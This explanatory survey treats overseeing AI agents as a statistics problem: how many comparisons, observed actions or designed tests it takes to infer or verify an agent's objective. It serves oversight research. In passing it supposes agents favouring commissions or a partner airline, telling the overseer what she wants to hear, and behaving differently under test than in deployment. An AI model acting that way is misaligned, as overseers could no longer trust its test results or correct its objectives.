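The last two columns show how often the agent would choose the cheap flight when that flight pays a unit more commission than its rival and when it pays a unit less. More pairs of the first kind make the overseer's estimate of the sum of the weights more exact but never reveal their difference, which a single comparison of the second kind begins to reveal. If only one pair in a hundred is of the second kind, the error in the difference is about ten times the error in the sum, and reducing it to the same level takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

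Coverage matters just as much when the options have no features in common and each has its own unknown value. Zhu and colleagues explain that the comparisons must then link all the options, directly or through a chain of other options. If the agent compares economy flights only with each other and business flights only with each other, the overseer can rank the flights within each group but not across the two groups.

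Recent theory has made these conditions more precise. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee and colleagues showed that the margin (the gap in value between the options) and the connectivity of the comparisons determine how much data is needed. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the share of pairs that a fitted reward function will put in the right order. For any margin k, that share is at least the proportion of pairs with a gap of k or more, minus an error term that falls as data accumulate. The error term is proportional to 1/k² and grows as connectivity weakens. An overseer can therefore get most of the ranking right fairly early if few options are close in value.

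Even good coverage doesn't help if the overseer is fitting the wrong kind of reward function. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound with two parts, one from limited data and one from the gap between the true reward and the best one in the family being fitted. More comparisons reduce only the first part. The proof uses a worst case in which each situation has its own preferred action, and learning one reveals nothing about the others. With 20 such situations, the learner has to answer 20 separate yes/no questions.

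The form of the answer also affects how much the overseer can learn. A full ranking of four flights has 24 outcomes and can carry up to 4.6 bits, while the name of the favourite alone can carry at most 2 bits. An overseer who reads only booking records sees just the favourite. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that, in the hardest cases, ranking every option from such choices requires a number of observations at least proportional to 1/P_min, where P_min is the smallest chance any option has of being chosen. If the least popular flight is chosen once in 1,000 bookings instead of once in ten, this minimum rises a hundredfold, and if it is never chosen, she cannot place it in the ranking.

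This earlier result is much less of an obstacle to an overseer who cares only about the options the agent most prefers, because it treats every pair as equally important, including pairs of flights the agent almost never books. But she may worry most about an option the agent rarely chooses, such as deceiving a customer, and then its low frequency is a problem.

### How many comparisons it took to train an agent

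The first large demonstration of learning from human comparisons used surprisingly few of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which behaviour was better. An agent then learned to maximise a reward function fitted to their answers.

Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the real reward. On those tasks, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as error-free ones. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons per game gave mixed results. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

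The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so they give the wrong answer about 5% of the time. Leaving ties aside, each answer then carries at most 0.71 bits, and 700 answers carry at most about 500 bits. This is far too little to determine the parameters of the neural network that represented the reward. It was enough because the researchers judged success by the agent's behaviour, so the fitted reward only had to be right where it affected what the agent did.

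The agent also ran into trouble when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, because it later reached situations that nobody had judged. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the fitted reward function has to extrapolate to such situations and can overestimate their reward, which leads the agent to seek them out.

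Zhu and colleagues proved that a similar failure can persist however many comparisons are collected. In their four-option problem, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated reward still loses at least 0.1 on average. A more cautious method marks down options that the data cover poorly, and its loss shrinks towards zero with more comparisons. The option that looks best to an overseer under a fitted reward function may therefore simply be the one with the least evidence against it.

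### Learning from purchases

Economists studied a version of this problem long before anyone trained an AI system on preferences. They observe what a buyer purchases at different prices and budgets, and try to infer the buyer's utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function. The basic theory assumes the buyer is perfectly rational, so each purchase gives firm evidence.

Explaining past purchases is easy if the utility function can take almost any shape, but it does not guarantee good predictions. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) describes Beigman and Vohra's 2006 result that, if the observer assumes only that the buyer prefers more of each good to less, no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions for every possible pattern of prices and budgets. There are always utility functions that fit every purchase so far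 but predict different next purchases.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth therefore assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the quantities bought. Their method tracks the ratio between the weights of each pair of goods. Suppose an AI purchasing agent stocks an office kitchen. When tea costs 3 and coffee costs 2, it buys more tea, so it values tea at least 1.5 times as much as coffee. When tea costs 4 and coffee still costs 2, it buys more coffee, so the ratio is at most 2. The observer can now predict that the agent will buy tea first whenever tea costs less than 1.5 times as much as coffee, and coffee first whenever tea costs more than twice as much.

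Their guarantee requires on the order of (n²/δ) ln(n²/δ) purchases, where n is the number of goods and δ is the allowed share of wrong predictions. For ten goods and a 5% error rate, this is about 15,000. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) reduced the requirement to the order of n/δ, which is 200 in the same example, and proved that no method can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

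The assumed form of the utility function makes an enormous difference:

| What the observer assumes | Purchases needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| The buyer prefers more to less | No finite number guarantees useful predictions |
| Each good's value falls in up to κ steps, at known quantities | κd/ε |
| Each unit of a good always has the same value | d/ε |
| The buyer needs goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes | A constant number |

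The last case is so easy because the buyer's basket directly shows the proportions. An observer who can set the prices can also learn faster. Zhang and Conitzer's *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent* does this with a form of binary search.

In all these cases, the observer learns to predict choices. Balcan and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the predicted basket is worth as much to the buyer as the one it chose. The observer never learns the scale of the utility function, and the kitchen agent's exact ratio between tea and coffee can remain unknown. If tea almost never costs between 1.5 and 2 times as much as coffee, the observer will make few mistakes even without knowing the exact ratio.

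The guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same range of prices and budgets. If the price of tea settles at 1.7 times the price of coffee, the observer can no longer tell from the record which one the agent will buy.

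## How many observed actions does it take?

Comparisons and purchases are single choices, but a deployed agent usually acts over many steps, and each action affects the situation it faces next. To explain an action, an overseer also has to know where the alternatives would have led. In most of the results below, learning this takes far more data than learning what the agent does.

### What counts as one observation

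Researchers measure how much data a method needs in different units. Some count transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. Others count trajectories, which are whole runs. A third group counts calls to a simulator, in which the overseer chooses any state and action and gets back a next state, along with the action the agent would take in the chosen state.

Suppose the booking agent makes 12 bookings for each customer. A thousand trajectories then contain 12,000 transitions, but few of these may involve wary customers if the agent rarely makes anyone wary. With a thousand simulator calls, the overseer sees only 1,000 transitions but can use all of them to study wary customers.

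### Finding one reward function that fits

The least ambitious goal is to find a single non-zero reward function that makes the agent's policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the overseer already knows the policy. She uses her samples, each the observed result of an action, to estimate the chances of moving between states. With n states and k actions, they proved that a number of samples of order

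n² log(nk)/β²

is enough. They often leave out β and write n² log(nk), but β can matter more than n. It measures how clear-cut the agent's choices are. There must be a reward function, with absolute values adding up to 1, under which the agent's action beats every alternative in every state by at least β. If some alternative always ties, β is zero and no finite number of samples is enough, because the slightest error in the estimated environment can make the policy look impossible to justify.

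In one of their experiments, with seven states and seven actions, β was about 0.0032, so the formula gives about 19 million samples, ignoring constant factors.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case every method needs a number of observations of order n log n. Here an observation is one step of a single long trajectory. They built a family of nearly identical problems:

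1. Each problem has n states and two actions. The agent always prefers the first action, which leads to every state with probability 1/n.
2. The other action shifts these probabilities slightly, in a different pattern for each problem.
3. Each problem comes with a reward function that makes the agent's preferred action best in that problem and in no other. The simplest family of this kind has n problems.
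4. A single step gives very little evidence about which problem the observer is looking at. The KL divergence between two problems is at most about 3.4/n per step, and by Fano's inequality the observer needs a total of roughly half of log n to be right more than half the time.

With 1,000 states, an observer who sees about 800 steps will still pick the wrong problem at least half the time. The agent's preferred action has the same effects in every problem, so the observer can only tell the problems apart by seeing what the rejected action does.

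The gap between the two bounds is wider than it looks, because β depends on n. In the family with the n log n bound, β shrinks in proportion to 1/n^1.5, so the upper bound becomes order n⁵ log(nk). For the seven-state experiment, a version of the lower bound that includes β gives about 370 steps, while the upper bound gives 19 million. Komanduru and Honorio tried five methods on this problem. All five failed more than half the time near 370 steps and improved only well above that.

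### Finding every reward function that fits

One reward function that fits is of limited use to an overseer, because many others fit equally well. The feasible reward set contains all of them, meaning every reward function under which the agent's policy is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case any method for estimating this set needs at least order

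(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

simulator calls. The symbols mean:

- S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in a run.
- ε is the permitted error, with rewards between −1 and 1. Every reward function in the true set must have a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε for any state, action and step, and the same must hold in reverse.
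- δ is the permitted probability of missing that target.

For a rational agent, the reward for a chosen action is the value of the current state minus the expected value of the next one. State values can be as large as H, so a small error in the chances of moving between states can cause an error H times larger in the reward. The overseer therefore needs to know these chances to within about ε/H, which takes around H²/ε² samples for each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step, or H³SA/ε² in total. The formula has an extra S because the set covers every possible assignment of values to states, so she has to learn the probability of each next state rather than a single average. If the environment works the same way at every step, she can pool her samples and H³ becomes H².

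Suppose the booking agent deals with 10 kinds of customer, chooses among 3 flights and makes 12 bookings per customer. The overseer accepts an error of up to 0.1 and a 1% risk that the error is larger.

| Calculation | Simulator calls |
|---|---|
| The formula above, without constants | 76 million |
| Proven minimum for the hardest problem of this size | 22,000 |
| Number at which uniform sampling is guaranteed to succeed | 5.5 billion |

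Uniform sampling calls the simulator once for each of the 360 combinations of customer, flight and step, and repeats this until the estimates are accurate enough. Metelli and colleagues proved that the number of calls it needs matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors, but here these amount to a factor of about 250,000. The formula is more useful for seeing how the number of calls grows. Doubling the number of bookings per customer multiplies it by eight, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.01% increases it by only about a third.

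Metelli and colleagues showed that an overseer who tries to save data by assuming more about the reward function, for example that it depends only on the state, can get an unstable answer. Suppose the booking agent cares only about whether customers end up trusting or wary, and it always sends them a discount code. With the code, 50.5% of customers end up trusting, compared with 50% without it, so if the agent has any preference, it must prefer trusting customers. But if the overseer estimates the 50.5% figure at 49.5%, she will conclude that the agent prefers wary ones. By the formula for how fast evidence builds up, telling 50.5% from 49.5% with a 1% risk of error takes about 23,000 customers.

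### How much of the cost comes from the agent?

The minimum of 22,000 calls does not cover learning the agent's policy, because Metelli and colleagues assumed that the overseer already knows it. If she does not, but the agent always acts the same way in a given state and step, she can learn the policy by observing each state and step once, which takes SH calls, or 120 in the example. An overseer who already knows the environment therefore needs only those 120 calls.

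The overseer needs more observations if the agent sometimes varies its actions in the same state. A perfectly rational agent does this only when several actions are equally good, so she needs to know which actions it ever takes, but not how often it takes each one. Rare actions can take many observations to see. If the agent takes an action 1% of the time in some state, she needs to observe it in that state 459 times to have a 99% chance of seeing that action. For an action it takes once in 10,000 times, she needs about 46,000 observations. If she can't assume a minimum frequency, no finite number of observations guarantees that chance. All of this holds even if she understands the environment completely.

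This reasoning also assumes that every action the agent takes is optimal, so a single mistake can lead to the wrong set of reward functions. If the agent is noisily rational, the overseer has to measure how often it takes each action instead. In the earlier example with trusting and wary customers, the agent booked the cheapest flight 73% of the time. Estimating the log-odds of that choice with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 500 bookings for each kind of customer.

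Whether the overseer can avoid needing the larger number of observed actions depends on where the system works. The rules of chess are public, and developers can run a coding agent in a copy of the software it will edit. Nobody has a comparable model of how customers respond to the flights they are offered.

### Is it harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner is given the reward function and looks for a policy that maximises it. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, concluded that inferring rewards is "not much harder" than this in a certain sense. The main difficulty in both is learning what actions lead to.

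They studied two settings without the kind of simulator that Metelli and colleagues assumed. In the offline setting, the overseer has only recorded episodes of fixed length. Their method lowers the estimated reward wherever the records contain little data, much like the cautious method for comparisons that Zhu and colleagues analysed. The number of episodes it needs grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. It also grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly the records cover the situations a chosen policy would visit, which are the only situations on which the overseer judges the estimated rewards.

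In the online situation, the overseer explores the environment herself and asks the agent what it would do in the states she reaches. She explores widely enough to plan for any reward function, because she doesn't yet know which ones she will need to consider. For both situations, Zhao and colleagues proved lower bounds that nearly match what their methods achieve.

These guarantees are weaker than the one Metelli and colleagues required, because they average the error over the states a policy visits. An overseer can accept this if she wants to know what the booking agent pursues with its usual customers, but it is less reassuring if she is worried about a situation that almost never appears in the records. Zhao and colleagues also proved that the learned rewards carry over to a new environment, but only if it is similar enough to the old one.

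### Watching several imperfect agents

A perfectly rational agent's choices don't show how strong its preferences are, but observing a less capable agent with the same objective can help reveal their strength. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, studied an overseer who watches one optimal agent and several imperfect ones. For each imperfect agent, she knows an upper limit ξ on how much reward it loses compared with the optimal one.

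Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the choice of flight has no effect on later bookings. The optimal agent books the cheapest flight, an imperfect one always books the flight with the highest commission, and ξ is 0.1. The reward for the cheapest flight must then be higher by between 0 and 0.1. Without data from the imperfect agent, the difference could be as large as 1.

An imperfect agent adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if its ξ is very large, since almost any reward function would then be consistent with its behaviour. Occasional mistakes are also less informative than regular ones. If the imperfect agent booked the commission flight only 10% of the time, the limit on the difference would be 0.1/0.1 = 1, which rules nothing out.

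Poiani and colleagues proved that observing extra agents doesn't reduce the number of simulator calls needed in the worst case, even though each call returns an action from every agent. The number can be much higher than for one agent when the imperfect agents choose partly at random. The extra data does leave the overseer with a smaller set of possible objectives.

Developers have plenty of imperfect agents available, including earlier versions of the same model. But ξ is hard to find because it measures lost reward under the objective the overseer is trying to learn. Training scores would provide ξ only if the model pursues what its training rewarded, and an overseer who could assume that would have little left to learn. The earlier versions would also have to share the current model's objective, which further training may have changed.

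### Replacing states with features

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states. Researchers often avoid this problem by describing states and actions with a small number of features. But Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) proved in *Reward Compatibility* that, without further assumptions, no method can learn the feasible reward set efficiently when there are very many states, even if both the rewards and the chances of moving between states are weighted sums of known features.

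They therefore changed the task from describing every reward function that fits to testing individual candidates. For each candidate, the overseer calculates how much reward the agent would be giving up if that were its objective, and accepts the candidate if this shortfall is below some threshold. A shortfall of 0 is a perfect fit. If the best policy for getting low prices would earn 10, and the booking agent's actual policy earns 9.5 by the same measure, the low-price candidate has a shortfall of 0.5.

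For this task, the data needed to learn the environment is at most of order

(H⁵d/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ))

where d is the number of features and ε is now the permitted error in the shortfall. The number of states no longer appears. With 10 features and the same values of H, ε and δ as before, the formula gives about 3.6 billion samples, whether there are a thousand states or a billion. The corresponding formula without features gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a million states and three actions. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, as well as the cost of observing the agent.

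An overseer with a short list of worrying objectives could check each one against the same estimate of the environment. A small shortfall is weak evidence that a candidate is the true objective, because the all-zero reward function always has a shortfall of zero. A large shortfall is more informative, because it means the agent is either not pursuing that objective or pursuing it badly.

### What this means for a language-model agent

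A language model's state includes all the text it has been given. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. No overseer can look at each of them even once, so bounds that depend on the number of states don't give her a usable figure.

The feasible reward set is also a poor fit for language models, which usually choose tokens partly at random and give almost every token some chance. If we assume that an agent takes only its best actions, the only reward functions left are those that score nearly all replies equally. An overseer has to allow for noise or for somewhat suboptimal choices, as Lazzati and colleagues do in a version of their method for imperfect agents.

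Other features of language models help the overseer. Each word a model writes changes the text in a known way, so she has no environment to learn while the model is writing. If she treats the whole reply as one action and ignores what happens afterwards, the results on single choices apply. She can also restore a saved conversation and sample the model's next action as often as she likes, which is impossible with a person and comes close to calling a simulator.

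These advantages shrink once the model acts as an agent over many steps, because its environment then includes websites, software and people that the overseer can't reset or predict. The bound with features grows steeply with task length, increasing 100,000-fold when a task goes from 12 steps to 120. That is a worst case, and real tasks may be far easier. Metelli and colleagues say that how to measure the difficulty of a particular problem is an open question.

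The bound with features also requires the overseer to know the complete list of features in advance and to be able to explore the environment. Many overseers of language-model agents have only logs, and Lazzati and colleagues leave combining features with recorded data to future work.

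## How much faster is it to choose the tests?

An overseer who chooses her own tests can skip questions whose answers she can already predict and ask those that split the remaining candidate objectives roughly in half.

Suppose the overseer wants to know how much commission will make the booking agent choose a flight that costs the customer 100 euros more. She knows the tipping point lies between 0 and 100 euros, and the agent answers consistently. She first offers 50 euros. If the agent takes it, the tipping point is no higher than 50, so she tries 25 next. Each answer halves the range, and after seven answers it is less than 1 euro wide. If she offered random amounts, she would need about 200 answers to expect a range that narrow, because most amounts would fall outside the remaining range. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) explains that, in general, halving finds a single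 unknown number to accuracy ε with order log(1/ε) answers.

### Several weights at once

When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the agent's choice between two options depends on the sign of the weighted sum of their differences. Learning theorists call such a rule a halfspace, because it cuts the space of possible questions in two. Let ε now be the share of new random comparisons that the overseer's estimated weights would get wrong. *Point Location and Active Learning* (2020) reviews a classic result that she needs on the order of d/ε random comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the answers are error-free. If she chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, she needs only on the order of d log(1/ε), under the standard assumptions that *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) sets out. For ten features and an error of 1%, that is about 1,000 random comparisons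 or about 66 chosen ones, ignoring constants. The figure of 66 is close to the minimum of about 60 bits from counting answers.

Halving is harder with several weights, because the remaining candidates fill an irregular region instead of an interval. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) describes a method that picks the question that best shrinks this region, and proves that the method is near-optimal when the possible questions are spread evenly over a sphere. In experiments, the method did much better than the common shortcut of asking the question whose answer the current best estimate is least certain about.

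A long list of possible features need not be a problem if only a few of them matter. *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces* (2018) gives a bound on the number of tests needed that grows in proportion to the number of relevant features, but only as a power of the logarithm of the total number of features. At an error of 1%, lengthening the list from a thousand features to a million raises the bound about fourfold.

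### When the advantage disappears

Halving leads the overseer towards near-ties, where a noisily rational agent answers almost at random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons again, and choosing them well saves only a constant factor. She can recover some of the advantage by raising the stakes. If the price difference and the commission both grow tenfold while the noise stays the same, she needs about a hundredth as many answers for the same accuracy.

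Noise does less damage if the agent's error rate stays below a fixed level η, even when the options are very close. The number of answers adaptive methods need then still grows logarithmically, but the guaranteed maximum rises sharply as η approaches one half. *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces with arbitrary bounded noise* (2020) also gives a bound for random questions, and one term in that bound grows as 1/(1 − 2η)⁶. This is about 4 when 10% of answers are wrong and a million when 45% are. These are upper bounds, so better methods may need fewer answers.

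Restricting which questions an overseer can ask can remove the advantage of choosing them, even without noise. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) proves that, with three or more features, there are collections of questions for which every adaptive method needs at least 1/ε answers, and random questions need only a logarithmic factor more. These collections were specially built for the proof, but an overseer who can use only the menus that real customers see has no guarantee that choosing among them will be much faster than picking at random.

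Rare behaviour causes a different problem. Suppose the agent reviews offers from suppliers and would accept only one random offer in 1,000. The overseer has to find an acceptable offer before she can start halving, which takes about 1,000 attempts. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that inventing her own offers doesn't solve this in general if she can only ask for a yes or no. Asking which of two offers the agent prefers helps, because she can then move step by step towards offers it would accept. But she has to choose each comparison based on earlier answers. Comparing random offers brings no improvement, since all of them will probably be far from any the agent would accept.

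### Choosing the environment

An overseer can also choose the environments in which the system acts. Amin and Singh studied an experimenter who can build any environment from a fixed set of states and see the agent's whole policy in it. Their method has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the list of candidates for the best state. She finds the worst state in the same way.
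2. In every other state, the agent can stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 70%, its reward for the current state is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter finds this probability by halving, for all the states at once.

The number of experiments is of order log(d/ε), where d is now the number of states and ε is the accuracy. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 27 experiments, with ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles. Each experiment reveals up to 1,000 choices, so 27 experiments can still involve 27,000 choices.

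Few overseers can build any environment they like. Amin and Singh proposed a greedy method for an experimenter who has to choose from a limited selection. She keeps track of all the reward functions that fit the behaviour so far. For each available environment, she works out the volume of these functions that the least informative response would eliminate, and she picks the environment where that volume is largest. If an ideal strategy could reach a certain reduction in volume in n experiments, the greedy method falls short of that reduction by at most 1% of the initial volume after about 4.6n experiments.

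The experiments used simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could move only the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The greedy method needed 16 mazes to match the better random method's final error. That is a much smaller reduction than the logarithm suggests, although the random methods had stopped improving by then. With a single maze, even the best of 100 layouts left an error above 5.

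### Counting surprises

Overseers may also have to learn from whatever tasks come up in deployment. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied this problem in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), with the machine as the learner. A human has a fixed reward function for every task, and each task adds a known reward of its own, such as a reward for parking a car. The machine proposes a policy for each new task. If that policy would score more than ε below the best one, the human is surprised and demonstrates the best policy. The aim is to keep the total number of surprises low.

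Their method encloses the remaining candidates in an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in d dimensions, and acts on the reward function at its centre. Each surprise rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the method then fits a smaller ellipsoid around what is left. With ten features, the volume falls by at least 4.4% each time. This limits the number of surprises to

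2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

which is about 1,570 for ten features and an ε of 0.01. Amin and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε), or about 66 without constants, if an adversary picks the tasks. When the learner picks them, order log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough, whatever the number of states.

Both upper bounds assume that the human demonstrates a complete policy. If the human demonstrates only single runs, the upper bound again grows with 1/ε², and in the same example it exceeds a million surprises.

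If the roles are swapped, the overseer predicts what the system will do and revises her estimate whenever she is wrong. The ellipsoid method still works on each wrong prediction if the system acts optimally for its own objective. The limit on surprises is harder to carry over, because it counts only mistakes with a loss greater than ε, and the overseer can't measure that loss without knowing the system's objective. If she counts every wrong prediction, she can keep being wrong indefinitely about choices between nearly equal options.

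Even where the limit applies, it does not determine when the surprises will come. A system that faces the same kind of task every day may be perfectly predictable for years while most of its objective remains unknown. The first unfamiliar task may then produce a harmful surprise. An overseer who chooses the tasks can make these surprises happen during testing.

### Measured savings

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose the environment where the learner's uncertainty about the reward function could lose the most reward. For each environment, they find the policy that would do best on average across the reward functions that are still plausible, then calculate how much less reward it would earn than the best policy for the true function. This avoids using tests to learn about rewards that could never affect behaviour.

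In one experiment, an agent headed for the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. Two runs in each of three designed mazes were enough to locate all three goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze, the agent would have kept going to the same goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal some of the goals, and some of those mazes were impossible to solve.

The results were less consistent in simulated control tasks, where each method was given 50 runs by an expert. The researchers trained a new policy on each learned reward function and scored it in environments that the expert had never visited. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

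| Task | One fixed environment | Randomly chosen environments | Designed choice of environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Choosing environments carefully helped in the maze and with Swimmer. With Hopper and HalfCheetah, the improvement came from variety alone, and the small differences between random and designed choices were within the margin of error. An overseer who lacks the resources to design environments may therefore gain a lot from testing in several different ones.

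*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies a learner who must travel through an unknown environment to reach the situations she wants to ask about. The paper's method, AceIRL, plans each trip to reduce future uncertainty as much as possible and concentrates on policies that could still turn out to be best. In the worst case, its guarantee is no better than the guarantee for sampling every situation equally with a simulator, but a second guarantee is better when the agent's preferred actions are clearly superior to the alternatives.

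In an environment with four long paths, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to find a reasonably good policy, compared with 17,800 for random exploration. In another environment, it needed 11,600 instead of 23,600. AceIRL made little or no difference in three smaller problems. A simpler version that only explored the most uncertain places needed 24,200 samples in the four-path environment, more than random exploration did. A simulator helped more than any of these strategies, reducing the number to about 1,900 even with uniform sampling.

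### Checking instead of learning

The savings can be much larger if the overseer only needs to verify alignment. In symbols, the criterion that Brown and colleagues set, ε-value alignment, is

V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Here V^π_R(s) is the expected total reward, under the human's reward function R, when the system starts in state s and follows its policy π. V*_R(s) is the highest expected total any policy could achieve from that state. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

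For a rational system, the overseer can check the reward function instead of the policy. The aligned reward set contains every reward function whose optimal policies are all optimal for the human too. It is smaller than the set of reward functions that fit the human's preferred policy, because it leaves out those under which a policy that is worse for the human ties with the preferred one. For example, it leaves out the all-zero reward function, which makes every policy optimal.

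Suppose the human gives low price a weight of 2 and short journeys a weight of 1, and the agent's rewards depend on the same two features. On the first menu, one flight is a unit cheaper and a unit slower than the other, so the human prefers the cheap one. On the second, the cheap flight is still a unit cheaper but three units slower, so the human prefers the fast one. An agent shares both preferences only if it gives price more than one but less than three times as much weight as speed. If every other menu is an easier choice than these two, such an agent will always book the right flight. An agent that weights price 2.5 times as much as speed therefore passes, although its objective differs from the human's. If it weighted the two equally, it would fail because it would be indifferent on the first menu and might book either flight.

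The general test also works by comparing actions. For each state, it compares every action the human considers best with every action the human considers worse, and requires the system's weights to strictly favour the best action. Many of these conditions follow from others, so the overseer can drop them. Brown and colleagues proved that a rational system whose reward is a weighted sum of the same k known features can be verified exactly with any of four kinds of query.

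| What the overseer can ask for | How she uses the answers | Queries needed | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward weights | Checks them directly | 1 | 1 |
| The reward of a chosen state | Solves equations for the weights | At most k | 10 |
| The value of a state or action | Works out rewards from differences in value, then the weights | At most k(m + 1), if an action can lead to m states | 60, if m is 5 |
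| A preference between two courses of action | Checks one condition per answer | Grows with the logarithm of the precision, for random pairs | Varies |

Choosing the preference questions can make a test very short. In a small grid world with a goal, dry land and water, two questions were enough: whether the system would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

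Observing a system's actions can't verify that it is exactly aligned, because it may choose partly at random. For example, an agent that books the wrong flight once in 1,000 times has a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000 bookings. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing the states in which to test the system, such as picking those where a wrong action would be worst for the human. A system that always acts optimally for the human passes under all three rules, but a misaligned one can pass too.

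### Why two environments can be enough

Brown and colleagues also adapted Amin and Singh's gambles into a test of only two environments. The human's rewards run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In every other state, the system can stay or take a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. In the first environment, the chance of reaching the best state is slightly below the human's reward for the current state, so the system should stay. In the second, that chance is slightly above the reward, so the system should gamble. A system that chooses correctly in every state of both environments must value each state almost exactly as the human does.

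The gap on either side is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.2, the gap is 0.01, so for a state worth 0.6 the two gambles offer chances of 59% and 61%. An error of 0.01 in every reward can add up to 0.1 over a run. It could make the human's best policy look 0.1 worse than it is and a rival policy look 0.1 better, so the system loses at most 0.2 by choosing the rival. This limit holds in any environment with the same states and human rewards, as long as the discount factor is no higher than 0.9.

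To learn the rewards, the overseer has to search for each one's value, which takes a logarithmic number of experiments. If she already knows what each reward should be, she can verify them all in two experiments by checking just above and just below each expected value. With 1,000 states, those two experiments still involve about 2,000 choices, compared with up to 27,000 for learning the rewards.

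The proof shows that a system is aligned if it passes, but a system that fails isn't necessarily misaligned, and the failure doesn't reveal what it is pursuing. A system that is indifferent between all states could also pass by chance, so the overseer has to rule out indifference separately.

### What the tests assume

The overseer can check a system against the human's reward function only if she knows that function. When Brown and colleagues inferred it from simulated human preferences in a driving task, one test with six questions classified every system correctly. In a small pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was right 72% of the time.

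The exact tests also assume a rational system. If an aligned system gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, it has a 26% chance of getting at least one of six questions wrong. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer cuts this to under 1%, but only if the mistakes are independent.

The assumption that the features are shared and known is stronger. A booking agent that also favours one airline would pass the test of price and speed if that airline appeared on neither menu. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be complex and learned from data, that an approximate match may be good enough, and that robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants. Such detection helps when the robot is missing one of the human's features, but the overseer of a language model has the opposite problem, because the model's objective may include a feature that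 is not on her list.

Finally, the system has to answer truthfully, but a system that knows which answers the overseer wants may give them regardless of its objective. The overseer could avoid relying on what the system says about itself by watching its behaviour in the two constructed environments, but those environments would look nothing like ordinary work. With a language model, the overseer would probably have to describe the gambles in words, and the model's choices would then also be stated preferences.

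## What if the behaviour reveals little?

An overseer can have millions of records of a system's behaviour and still know little about its objective, even if the system is hiding nothing. Two objectives may lead to different actions only in rare situations. The system may have settled on its preferred options and stopped trying others. It may also act differently in tests than in ordinary work, in which case test results don't show how it behaves in ordinary work.

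### Objectives that rarely disagree

Suppose one booking agent always aims for the lowest price. Another does the same, except that it prefers a partner airline whenever that airline's fare is within 5 euros of the cheapest. If such a fare is available in 1% of requests, the two agents make identical bookings in the other 99%.

Let q be the share of situations in which two objectives lead to different actions. A random situation fails to separate them with probability 1 − q, and n independent situations all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one that separates them, the overseer needs this probability to be 0.05 or less, so

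n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

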